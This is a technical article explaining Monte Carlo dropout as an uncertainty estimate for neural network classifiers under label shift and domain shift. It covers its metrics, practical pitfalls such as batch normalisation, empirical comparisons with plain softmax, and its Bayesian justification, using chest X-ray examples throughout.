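# Monte Carlo dropout as an uncertainty estimate under label shift and domain shift

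## Dropout, predictive uncertainty and the kinds of shift

Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) estimates how uncertain a neural network is about a prediction. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step. MC dropout keeps doing this after training, repeats each prediction several times and uses the disagreement between the repeats as a measure of uncertainty. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, presented it as a way to get uncertainty from existing networks without changing the network or its training, which explains much of its popularity. Users most want such an estimate when new data differ from the training data. How much it helps them depends on what has changed in the data and what they want the estimate for.

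### What a softmax output means

A classifier takes an input x, say a chest X-ray, and picks a label y from a fixed list. Suppose the list is healthy, pneumonia and collapsed lung. The last layer of the network produces one score for each label, z₁ to z_K, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

p(y = k | x) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 6, 3 and 0 become 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002.

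Gal and Ghahramani complained that people often "erroneously" read a softmax output of 0.95 as a 95% chance of being right, and there are several reasons to agree with them. Training usually sets a target of 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest, so a network can lower its training error by inflating the gaps between scores on examples it already gets right. Softmax also depends only on those gaps. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same output as 2, 1 and 0, which discards anything the overall size of the scores might have revealed about the input. Finally, the outputs must sum to 1 over the labels on the list, so a network whose labels are healthy, pneumonia and collapsed lung has to divide all the probability among those three even when the input is a photograph of a cat.

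A worse problem arises far from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Such a network computes a function made of linear pieces. A straight path away from the training data eventually stays inside one piece, where the gap between the top score and the others almost always grows in proportion to the distance. The top softmax probability then approaches 1, so the network becomes most confident where it has no data. This is a mathematical property of the architecture, so it also holds for larger networks of this type.

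### Dropout as a training method

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) as a form of regularisation, which is any constraint or noise in training that discourages a network from fitting chance patterns in its training set. Each time they presented a training case, they set each hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) to zero with probability 0.5. That probability is the dropout rate, d, and one random choice of which units to zero is a dropout mask. Because any unit may be zeroed, no unit can depend on particular others to correct its errors, and each has to compute something useful in combination with many different sets of units.

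Dropout's gains were large for their time. On MNIST, a benchmark with 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, the best published result for a plain network was 160 errors. Dropout with a cap on the size of the weights reduced this to about 130, and also dropping 20% of the input pixels reduced it to about 110. Later networks make far fewer errors on MNIST, but dropout remained in use.

Hinton and colleagues switched dropout off at test time. They used every unit and halved its outgoing weights, because twice as many units were active as in training. For a general dropout rate d, the weights are multiplied by 1 − d. Current software usually rescales during training instead, so the weights need no adjustment at test time. In a code example from Lelarge and Bursuc's lecture slides, *Towards deep learning for the real world*, a dropout layer with d = 0.75 turns a row of ones into zeros and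 fours, since 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4. With either convention, the network gives the same output each time it is run on the same scan.

Hinton and colleagues defended this single pass as a substitute for averaging that takes little compute. A layer of N hidden units has 2^N possible masks, each of which defines a slightly different network. For one hidden layer with a softmax output and d = 0.5, the single pass gives exactly the geometric mean of the 2^N predictions, rescaled to sum to 1. This is because a label's score is a sum of contributions from the hidden units, and each unit is present in half of the masks, so the average score over all masks equals the score of the full network with its outgoing weights halved. The single pass discards the spread of the 2^N predictions around their centre, which MC dropout is meant to recover.

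### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the data are noisy or because the network has learned too little. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) illustrates noise with a ruler in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Repeated measurements of a table differ slightly because the markings never line up perfectly with the edge, and further readings do not make the ruler more precise. Uncertainty that more data of the same sort cannot reduce is called aleatoric.

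His other example is a classifier trained on 100 photographs of dogs and one of a cat. It classifies dogs well but misclassifies many cats. The remedy is to collect more photographs of cats and retrain it. Uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, and that more data could reduce, is called epistemic.

Ambiguous labels and unfamiliar inputs can produce the same softmax output. If radiologists call a certain faint shadow pneumonia half the time, a network trained on plenty of such scans should learn to output 0.5. It may also output 0.5 for a kind of scan that was absent from its training set. The output alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, although a new hospital using the network should worry much more about the unfamiliar scan.

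### What changes when a classifier moves

Let p(x, y) be the joint distribution of scans and diagnoses at the hospital where the classifier learned, and q(x, y) the distribution at the hospital that now wants to use it. Either distribution can be split in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

The first version describes which scans occur and the correct diagnosis for each. The second describes how common each disease is and what it looks like on a scan.

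Suppose the new hospital has a different scanner, and its images are brighter and grainier. This is domain shift, in which the inputs change while the list of diseases stays the same. The textbook version is covariate shift, where q(x) differs from p(x) but q(y | x) = p(y | x), so an identical image should get the same diagnosis in both places. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanners, acquisition protocols and patient populations as common causes of domain shift. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) uses a separate term, acquisition shift, for changes in scanner or protocol. The same patch of grey may mean different things on two machines, so real equipment fits the covariate-shift equation only roughly, and the looser term "domain shift" is safer.

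Suppose the new hospital uses the same scanner but sees far more pneumonia. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) defines label shift as a change in the class frequencies p(y) while p(x | y), the appearance of each class, stays the same. The right diagnosis for a given scan can still change. If a shadow is 20 times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, and 1.2% of patients at the old hospital have pneumonia, Bayes' rule gives a patient there with the shadow about a 20% chance of having it. If 34.2% of patients at the new hospital have pneumonia, the chance is about 91%. A classifier that outputs 0.20 for this scan is right at the old hospital and badly wrong at the new one, although the image contains nothing unfamiliar. Its output can be corrected for the new class frequencies if someone can estimate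 them.

Finally, a new disease may appear, so that p(y) = 0 and q(y) > 0 for some label y. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, give the example of a classifier of dogs and cats that is shown a monkey and must incorrectly label it as one or the other. Lipton and colleagues explicitly exclude this situation because their correction uses the ratio q(y)/p(y), which would require dividing by zero for an unseen class.

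Authors use "label shift" both for changed class frequencies and for unseen classes. Liu and colleagues treat the monkey as "open-set label shift", a special case of label shift. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) groups changed frequencies and previously unseen classes as "label distribution shifts". Valdenegro-Toro defines label shift as a change in the distribution of labels, and later applies the term to inputs whose labels do not occur in the training set. Others use a separate term for unseen classes. Lelarge and Bursuc list them as "open-set recognition", while *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) uses "semantic shift". One survey, *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), classifies the appearance of a new disease in a pandemic as covariate shift. A claim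 that a method "handles label shift" therefore means little without knowing whether the test data contained changed class frequencies, unseen classes or both.

These changes occur together in hospital data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. The images also differed enough for a network to identify the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai scans. When the researchers trained a pneumonia classifier on NIH scans and moved it to Mount Sinai, the chance that it scored a random pneumonia scan above a random scan without pneumonia fell from 0.750 to 0.695.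 The move affected its calibration much more, with a calibration plot slope of 10.4 where the ideal is 1. The slope for the reverse move was 0.047.

That study is eight years old, but the basic problem persists. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review from October 2025, found lower performance on outside data in all six studies it covered. In one of them, specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom the system correctly clears, fell from 94% to 70%.

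### Two meanings of "unseen dataset"

Researchers often test uncertainty on an "unseen dataset", a phrase that is also ambiguous. The dataset may have the same labels as the training set. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) rotated and shifted MNIST digits, which doesn't change their labels, so one can check whether confidence falls as accuracy does. Or the dataset may share no labels with the training set. Ovadia and colleagues also tested their digit classifiers on Not-MNIST, a dataset of letters. Every answer is then wrong, so accuracy is meaningless and one can only check whether the network becomes less confident.

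A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence about the other. Valdenegro-Toro divides datasets that share no labels with the training data into "near" ones, which resemble that data and are hard to detect, and "far" ones, which are easy to detect. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, CIFAR-100 is near and handwritten digits are far.

### Three jobs and how to score them

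An uncertainty estimate can serve three purposes. A doctor weighing treatment needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 30% of patients given a 30% chance of pneumonia should have it. A department that can reread only one scan in ten needs to know which predictions are most likely to be wrong, and a ranking is enough for this even if the underlying scores are too high or too low. A hospital worried about new diseases or a knee scan in the chest queue needs a flag for unfamiliar inputs.

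A model that ranks patients well can still give poor probabilities or decisions. In 2026, *NeuroPlast*, a study of medical image classifiers, moved a pneumonia model from a cohort of children in Guangzhou to scans from Qatar and Bangladesh. The model still ranked a random pneumonia scan above a random normal one with probability 0.949, but its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5% because it now called pneumonia in about 41% of the normal scans.

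Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. If 60 predictions have 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and 40 have 60% confidence and 65% accuracy, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The result depends on the grouping, so values from papers that group differently are not strictly comparable.

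A model can also have a low ECE without being useful. Ovadia and colleagues point out that a model which ignores its input and always returns the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated. At NIH, such a model would predict no pneumonia for every patient with 98.8% confidence and be right 98.8% of the time. At Mount Sinai, it would have the same confidence but be right only 65.8% of the time, so its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.33.

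The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. If a model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9, the two-class score is 0.01 when the patient has it and 0.81 when the patient does not. With more classes, authors add up the squared errors over all labels, and some then divide by the number of labels. Like ECE, the Brier score mainly measures calibration, but it also rewards a model for separating patients who differ, which ECE does not. It can be misleading when a class is rare. A model that gives every NIH patient a 1.2% chance of pneumonia scores about 0.012, which looks excellent even though the model cannot tell which patients are more likely to have it.

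AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well an uncertainty score flags unfamiliar inputs. It is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores as more uncertain than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. If two unfamiliar scans score 0.9 and 0.4 and two familiar ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the unfamiliar scan has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. The same calculation measures how well uncertainty ranks errors if wrong and right answers replace unfamiliar and familiar inputs. The hospital figures of 0.750, 0.695 and 0.949 compare sick patients with healthy ones, so they measure diagnosis rather than uncertainty.

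AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores. Halving every score leaves it unchanged, so a high AUROC is not evidence of calibration. It also does not rule out confident mistakes. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network with MC dropout on MNIST and tested it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The AUROC was 0.97, but some clothing images still received very low uncertainty.

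## How sampling dropout masks produces an uncertainty score

MC dropout measures how much a network's output changes when different units are dropped. A digit classifier can therefore give some pictures of clothing very low uncertainty, because its output for them barely changes.

### The algorithm

Start with a network that learned its task with dropout, and leave dropout on. For a new input x:

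1. Draw a dropout mask at rate d.
2. Make one forward pass, which means running x through the network with that mask, and record the output.
3. Repeat with a new mask each time until there are T outputs.
4. Average the outputs to get the prediction.
5. Compute an uncertainty score from the same T outputs.

The learned weights stay fixed, so any difference between passes comes from the masks.

A regression network outputs a number, such as a patient's blood pressure. If pass t outputs f_t, the predictive mean and variance are

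mean = (1/T) Σ f_t

variance = 1/τ + (1/T) Σ (f_t − mean)²

Gal and Ghahramani give these formulas in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, where 1/τ represents noise in the data. Their formula for τ is τ = (1 − d)l² / (2Nλ), where N is the number of training examples, λ is the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and l is a length-scale that expresses how smooth they expect the function to be. In their experiments, they searched for the τ that best fitted held-out data. Since 1/τ is the same for every input, only the variation between masks can make the uncertainty score differ between inputs.

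For a classifier, let p_t(k) be the probability of label k in pass t. The prediction is the average over passes, p̄(k) = (1/T) Σ p_t(k), and there are three common scores:

predictive entropy: H = −Σ p̄(k) log p̄(k), summed over the labels

mutual information: I = H − (1/T) Σ H_t, where H_t is the entropy of pass t on its own

variation ratio: V = 1 − (number of passes that vote for the most popular label) / T

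Predictive entropy measures total uncertainty. It is zero when the average prediction puts all its probability on one label, and highest when all labels are equally likely. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual passes leaves the mutual information, which is the part of the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between masks. People usually interpret the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty and the average entropy of the passes as aleatoric uncertainty. This assumes that the masks disagree on inputs the network has learned too little about.

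The variation ratio V has two versions. In one, each pass votes for its most probable label. In the other, each pass draws a label at random according to its probabilities. As the number of passes T grows, this second version approaches 1 minus the highest average probability of any label.

### Three inputs

Suppose a two-class network receives inputs A, B and C. The maximum entropy for two classes is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

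| Input | Outputs of the passes | Average prediction | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of the passes | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| B | Half (0.95, 0.05), half (0.05, 0.95) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.495 |
| C | All (0.95, 0.05) | (0.95, 0.05) | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |

Predictive entropy is the same for A and B, although every mask is undecided about A and confident about B. Mutual information separates A from B, but it is zero for both A and C, so someone who looks only at mutual information would treat a toss-up like a confident prediction. The variation ratio with randomly drawn labels is about 0.5 for A and B and 0.05 for C, so it groups them the same way predictive entropy does.

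Input C is the dangerous one because all its uncertainty scores are low, whether it is an ordinary scan of pneumonia or a photograph of a cat that happens to produce a strong pneumonia score under every mask. More passes will not help distinguish the two. Input A could also be unfamiliar, and its predictive entropy is high, but a single pass without dropout would probably have given 0.5 as well. MC dropout therefore adds information to an ordinary softmax output only for inputs like B, where changing the mask changes the prediction.

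### The rotated digit

Gal and Ghahramani illustrated this in 2015 with LeNet, a small image network from 1998. They trained it on MNIST with a dropout rate of 0.5. They then rotated an image of the digit 1 in steps to make 12 images and ran each through the network 100 times. The predicted label was 1 for the first five images, 5 for the next two and 7 for the last five.

Gal and Ghahramani plotted the scores from every pass, both before and after the softmax. For the first image, the scores for the label 1 were far from those for the other labels. For the images that the network classified as 5, the scores for different labels overlapped, and a label's softmax probability could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1 depending on the mask. These images resemble input B. They suggested having a person label such an image, even if a single pass gives one label a high softmax probability.

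The example is persuasive about those two images, but it involves a single digit and a plot that readers judge by eye, so it does not establish that uncertainty rises steadily as an image becomes stranger. The example also used last-layer dropout, which masks only the activations that feed the final layer. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found that this version reacts less to shifted data than dropout throughout the network.

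### The dropout rate

The dropout rate has two effects that are hard to separate. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the rate controls both the strength of regularisation in training and the size of the uncertainty afterwards.

A little arithmetic explains the second effect. Suppose a label's score is the sum of contributions c₁, c₂ and so on from the units below it. Dropout with the usual rescaling keeps the average score the same and gives it a variance across masks of

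d/(1 − d) × (c₁² + c₂² + …)

The first factor is 0.11 when d = 0.1 and 1 when d = 0.5. With the same weights and input, raising d from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore triples the standard deviation of the score.

Training complicates the effect of the dropout rate on uncertainty because the weights adapt to the rate. *Deep Insights*, a chapter on the theory behind the method, reports that a lower rate gives less predictive uncertainty for a network of fixed size, and that larger networks need higher rates. But when Gal and Ghahramani compared rates of 0.1 and 0.2 on a small regression problem, the uncertainty differed early in training and was nearly the same by the end.

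The dropout rate matters less if the aim is only to rank predictions. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) trained ten networks at each rate from 0.1 to 0.9 on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, then measured how well the uncertainty scores identified wrong answers. On the digits and CIFAR-10, the scores worked about equally well at any rate up to 0.7, although on CIFAR-10 they gradually got worse from around 0.4. Weiss and Tonella recommended a rate of 0.2 to 0.3 and advised against raising it just to add randomness. Like AUROC, their measure depends only on the order of the scores, so someone who needs calibrated probabilities or a fixed alarm threshold has more reason to tune the rate.

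The dropout rate that gives the best accuracy can also be low. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) found that accuracy peaked at rates between 0.08 and 0.18, and used 0.125. The benchmark in *probly* (2026) uses 0.5, so uncertainty values from the two are not directly comparable.

Alternatively, the network can learn its dropout rates. A mask of zeros and ones does not change smoothly with d, so ordinary gradient descent cannot adjust d through it. *Concrete Dropout* replaces the mask with a smooth approximation, which lets each layer learn its own rate. The learned rates also provide a check on the common practice of using low rates in early layers and high rates in later ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) applies the method to a network with 25 dropout layers, each with a learned rate, that predicts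 the outcome of car crashes. Its training objective combines the prediction error with a term for the entropy of the masks. The motivation is that the spread collapses if the rate is too low and the predictions deteriorate if it is too high.

### Which layers, and at what cost

Gal and Ghahramani's theory assumes dropout before every layer of weights, but in practice people often put it only near the output. Ovadia and colleagues placed it before every convolutional and fully connected layer of their CIFAR-10 network except the one that takes the raw input, and tested last-layer dropout separately.

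The early layers of an image classifier turn pixels into features, such as a patch of texture or the edge of a lung, and the final layer combines these into scores. With last-layer dropout, the features are the same in every pass and only their combination varies. If the early layers give a knee scan the same features as a healthy chest scan, the two will have the same average prediction and the same uncertainty. Dropout in the early layers may give the two scans different features in some passes.

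The attraction of last-layer dropout is its price. Let M be the computation for one full pass and L the computation for the final layer alone. Ovadia and colleagues give the costs as

dropout throughout: T × M

last-layer dropout: M + (T − 1) × L

If the final layer accounts for 1% of the network's computation, drawing 50 samples takes 50 times the computation of a single full pass with dropout throughout, and about 1.5 times with last-layer dropout. Both versions store one set of weights, whereas a deep ensemble of T networks stores T sets.

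Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run in parallel, for example by putting T copies of the input in a batch and giving each its own mask, so the user waits no longer than for one pass. This shortens the wait without reducing the computation, and Weiss and Tonella object that small devices may be unable to run the passes in parallel. *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) instead tries to reduce the computation. Multilevel sampling makes many rough estimates that each take little computation, then corrects them with a few that take much more.

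### How many passes

The average prediction settles fairly quickly as the number of passes, T, increases. Its standard error is the standard deviation across masks divided by the square root of T. For input B, the probability of the first label has a standard deviation of 0.45, so the standard error is about 0.20 with 5 passes, 0.10 with 20 and 0.045 with 100. This is close to the worst case, because the standard deviation of a probability cannot exceed 0.5.

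The mutual information estimate is also too low on average when there are too few passes. A single pass always gives zero. Suppose each pass on B produces one of its two answers with equal chance. Two passes will agree half the time, and the estimate is then zero, so the average estimate from two passes is 0.247, half the true value of 0.495. With ten passes, the average is about 0.452.

In most experiments, a few dozen passes are enough, and for some purposes far fewer. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues varied the number of passes on increasingly blurred CIFAR-10 images. The Brier score improved with more passes, but the gains shrank after about five, and extra passes made little difference to last-layer dropout. They still used 128 passes in their main image experiments. Weiss and Tonella found that about 20 passes were enough for most scores. The exception was the variation ratio. With T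 passes, it can only take values in steps of 1/T, which makes it hard to set a precise alarm threshold.

More recent results are similar. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 passes for its binary classifiers, and changing this to 50 or 500 had no significant effect. In *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a network that labels every pixel of an image was no better calibrated with up to 20 passes than with two.

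The number of passes needed depends on the score. The Brier score and calibration depend only on the average prediction, while mutual information also depends on the spread, so an experiment that finds five passes sufficient for the Brier score does not justify using five for mutual information. It is better to check the score one intends to use. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), a study of brain tumour classification, does this by trying 10 to 100 passes and finding where the average uncertainties stop changing much. This check can still suggest too few passes, because random errors for individual patients partly cancel in the average.

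### Batch normalisation

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each unit's output to have mean 0 and variance 1. These layers calculate the mean and variance from the current batch during training, but at test time they use running averages stored during training.

Dropout can make those stored values wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift*, consider a unit whose output has mean c and variance v. If dropout comes just before batch normalisation, the variance during training is

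(c² + v)/(1 − d) − c²

When dropout is off, the variance returns to v, but the next layer still rescales using the larger stored variance. With c = 0 and d = 0.5, the actual variance is half the stored one. With the same d, c = 1 and v = 1, it is a third. *How to Use Dropout Correctly on Residual Networks with Batch Normalization* (2023) gives an example with a variance of 10 in training and 2 at test time, so an output that should have variance 1 after normalisation has variance 0.2. The error can grow in later layers.

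A wide layer of weights between dropout and batch normalisation reduces the mismatch. The layer adds up many inputs, so the random effects of their masks partly cancel, while what the inputs share accumulates. Li and colleagues use this to explain why dropout helps Wide ResNet, an image network with unusually wide layers, but often harms narrower networks.

The mismatch comes from switching dropout off, which MC dropout doesn't do. Batch normalisation's stored values should therefore suit MC dropout better than they suit the ordinary single pass. In experiments that compare the two on the same network, MC dropout may look good partly because batch normalisation has made the single pass worse.

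MC dropout can easily cause a different problem by accident in networks with batch normalisation. Many software libraries have one switch that puts the whole network in training mode. This turns dropout on, but it also makes batch normalisation normalise with the current batch's statistics, so the prediction for one patient depends on which other patients are in the batch. The remedy is to keep everything except dropout in test mode, as the crash simulation study does.

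Li and colleagues also tried putting dropout after the last batch normalisation layer. This removes the mismatch but is a drawback for MC dropout, because the masks can then affect only the end of the network. The astronomical spectra study instead puts dropout after each batch normalisation step, so the masks affect more of the network, but later normalisation layers still receive noise from earlier dropout.

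### Adding dropout afterwards

Gal and Ghahramani's argument covers only networks trained with dropout, so uncertainty scores call for caution when the dropout layers were added to a finished network that had never used dropout.

Suppose two units contribute +10 and −9 to a score, for a total of 1 when both are present. With d = 0.5 and the usual rescaling, the four possible masks give scores of 0, 20, −18 and 2. The average is still 1, but the standard deviation is about 13. If each unit had contributed 0.5 instead, the scores would be 0, 1, 1 and 2, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

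Without dropout in training, nothing favours the second arrangement over the first. Training with dropout would tend to move the network away from the first arrangement, because its widely varying scores would produce large errors. If someone adds dropout layers only after training, the resulting spread may therefore reflect how the network happened to distribute the computation across its units, even on inputs it handles well. The average prediction can also get worse, because the average of the softmax outputs can differ greatly from the softmax of the average scores. Further training with dropout on is a sensible precaution, and anyone who skips it should at least check accuracy and calibration on held-out data.

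### Is it better than a plain softmax output?

Holm, Wright and Augenstein (2022), in *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification*, tested whether 50 dropout passes have an advantage over one ordinary pass, which already gives a confidence score. They tested two networks on five text datasets, including news articles, film reviews and product reviews. One network used GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, and the other used the early language model BERT. They applied dropout to the last layer, with d = 0.5 and 50 passes.

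Their first test removed the texts with the highest uncertainty and measured performance on the rest with the F1 score, which combines how many texts of each class the network finds with how often it is right when it names that class. A good uncertainty score should remove mainly errors. These are the results for 20 Newsgroups, a collection of news articles in 20 classes:

| Network | Uncertainty score | F1, all articles | F1, after removing 40% |
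|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Softmax, one pass | 0.858 | 0.974 |
| BERT | Entropy of the votes from 50 passes | 0.859 | 0.970 |
| BERT | Average softmax from 50 passes | 0.859 | 0.949 |
| GloVe | Softmax, one pass | 0.796 | 0.940 |
| GloVe | Entropy of the votes from 50 passes | 0.797 | 0.942 |
| GloVe | Average softmax from 50 passes | 0.797 | 0.896 |

The single pass did as well as the best version of MC dropout. The poor result for the average softmax is surprising, since averaging over masks in the last layer would normally give a ranking close to the single pass's. Calibration was also similar, with ECE differing by less than 0.01 on each of the five datasets. Changing the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.5 barely affected the F1 score after removals.

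Holm and colleagues conclude that MC dropout takes at least ten times as long as softmax. In their measurements, the passes took 12 times as long on Amazon reviews and 84 times as long on 20 Newsgroups. Even 50 complete passes should take only about 50 times as long as one, so part of the 84-fold difference must come from the way the code ran. Counting votes took another 12 seconds on 20 Newsgroups and 216 seconds on the film reviews, compared with about a second for the passes, while averaging the outputs took almost no time.

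MC dropout did better when the task was harder. Adding random noise to BERT's representations of the 20 Newsgroups articles made softmax highly overconfident, but MC dropout much less so. The noise is only a crude imitation of domain shift, but this is where the extra passes ought to help. On clean text, the predictions from different masks seldom disagree, so their average is close to the ordinary prediction.

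Weiss and Tonella reached a similar conclusion for images. They tested a system that refuses to answer when uncertainty is too high, and scored it on the share of images it accepted and its accuracy on those images. They write that plain softmax outperformed MC dropout, but their rankings are mixed. Softmax did better on traffic signs and MC dropout on CIFAR-10, and the scores often differed very little. On corrupted MNIST digits, for example, with a threshold that rejected about 10% of clean validation images, both methods accepted 49% of the corrupted images and raised accuracy from about 75% to 96%.

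Both studies are from 2022 and used networks that are small by current standards. Neither settles whether MC dropout beats a plain softmax, even when dropout is applied only to the last layer. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2020 study by Brosse and colleagues that found last-layer dropout clearly better, but add that it recovers only part of the benefit of dropout throughout the network. Holm and colleagues acknowledge that full MC dropout might have done better in their tests. They also left out temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a constant fitted on held-out data and often makes softmax less overconfident with almost no extra computation.

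## The Bayesian interpretation and the case against it

Gal and Ghahramani argued that a network trained with dropout already performs approximate Bayesian inference, so the spread across masks reflects what the training data have left uncertain. Papers still give this as the method's justification. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026), for example, repeats the argument before turning to a related technique that skips whole layers at random. If the argument is sound, it gives a theoretical reason to expect more disagreement between masks on unfamiliar inputs; otherwise, the case for the method rests on experiments alone.

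### A posterior over weights

Ordinary training produces one setting of a network's weights, although many other settings might fit the training scans about as well and give different answers on new ones. A Bayesian keeps all of them and gives each a probability. Let ω stand for all the weights, X for the training inputs and Y for their labels. The prior, p(ω), says how plausible each setting is before seeing any data, and is usually a bell curve around zero for each weight. Bayes' rule then favours the settings that predict the training labels well:

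p(ω | X, Y) = p(Y | X, ω) p(ω) / p(Y | X)

The result is the posterior. To predict the label y of a new input x, one averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by their posterior probability:

p(y | x, X, Y) = ∫ p(y | x, ω) p(ω | X, Y) dω

Suppose half of the posterior probability belongs to networks that give a scan a 95% chance of pneumonia, and half to networks that give it 5%. The training data then leave the diagnosis uncertain, and mutual information measures that uncertainty. People would like to interpret disagreement between dropout masks the same way.

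Computing p(Y | X) requires a sum over every possible setting of the weights, which is infeasible for a network of useful size.

Variational inference avoids the sum by choosing a simpler family of distributions, q(ω), and looking for the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p), which is the average of log(q(ω)/p(ω)) when ω comes from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Measuring the divergence from the posterior directly would require knowing the posterior, but one can minimise this instead:

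−∫ q(ω) log p(Y | X, ω) dω + KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω))

The first term is small when networks drawn from q fit the training data, and the second grows as q moves away from the prior. Their sum differs from the divergence between q and the posterior only by log p(Y | X), which does not depend on q, so the same q minimises both. That q is the best approximation to the posterior within the family, but it may still be a poor one.

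### From dropout to variational inference

In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, the family q consists of learned weights multiplied by random zeros. For each layer,

W = M · diag(z)

where M is the matrix of learned weights and each entry of z is 0 with probability d and 1 otherwise. A zero removes every weight leading out of one unit. Drawing a network from q is therefore the same as drawing a dropout mask.

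The derivation then matches the two terms of the variational objective to the two parts of an ordinary training loss. The data-fit term is a sum over the N training examples, with each example contributing an average over all masks. Gal and Ghahramani estimate each average from a single random mask and draw a new one every time the example comes up, just as dropout training does.

For the divergence term, they give each weight a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1/l². A small length-scale l permits large weights and hence rapid changes in the output. The divergence is then approximately

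(1 − d) (l²/2) ‖M‖² + a constant

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Large weights are improbable under the prior, so they raise the divergence, and the factor 1 − d appears because each weight is present in only that share of the masks.

As before, 1/τ is the variance of the noise in the data. Dividing the whole objective by τN gives

(1/N) Σ E_n + ((1 − d) l² / (2Nτ)) ‖M‖²

where E_n is the error on example n, which for regression is half the squared error plus a constant. Dropout training with weight decay of strength λ minimises

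(1/N) Σ E_n + λ ‖M‖²

The two agree if λ = (1 − d) l² / (2Nτ), which gives the formula for τ used earlier:

τ = (1 − d) l² / (2Nλ)

With 1,000 examples, d = 0.1, l = 1 and λ = 0.0001, τ is 4.5, which implies noise with a standard deviation of about 0.47. On this reading, doubling the weight decay to improve accuracy also doubles the assumed noise variance or changes the assumed smoothness. The match also requires stronger decay for the biases (the constants added to each unit's input) because dropout never removes them. At d = 0.5, they need twice the decay of the weights.

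Gal and Ghahramani state their result in terms of a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, with a covariance function that specifies how closely the outputs for any two inputs are related. A wide layer of random units approximates a Gaussian process, and a stack of such layers approximates a deep Gaussian process. They write that dropout is "mathematically equivalent to an approximation" of this deep model. The equivalence is between two training objectives and doesn't establish that the approximation is close.

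### The evidence in 2016

Gal and Ghahramani tested the uncertainty on ten regression datasets. They compared MC dropout with an earlier form of variational inference by Alex Graves and with probabilistic backpropagation, another approximate Bayesian method. Their measures were the root mean squared error (RMSE) and the log-likelihood, which is the average log of the probability density that a method gives to the correct answer. A higher log-likelihood is better, and it rewards a method for stating the right amount of uncertainty as well as for accurate predictions. Three of the datasets show the pattern:

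| Dataset | Examples | RMSE: Graves | RMSE: prob. backprop. | RMSE: MC dropout | Log-lik.: Graves | Log-lik.: prob. backprop. | Log-lik.: MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 506 | 4.32 | 3.01 | 2.97 | −2.90 | −2.57 | −2.46 |
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 308 | 6.89 | 1.02 | 1.11 | −3.43 | −1.63 | −1.55 |
| Protein structure | 45,730 | 4.84 | 4.73 | 4.36 | −2.99 | −2.97 | −2.89 |

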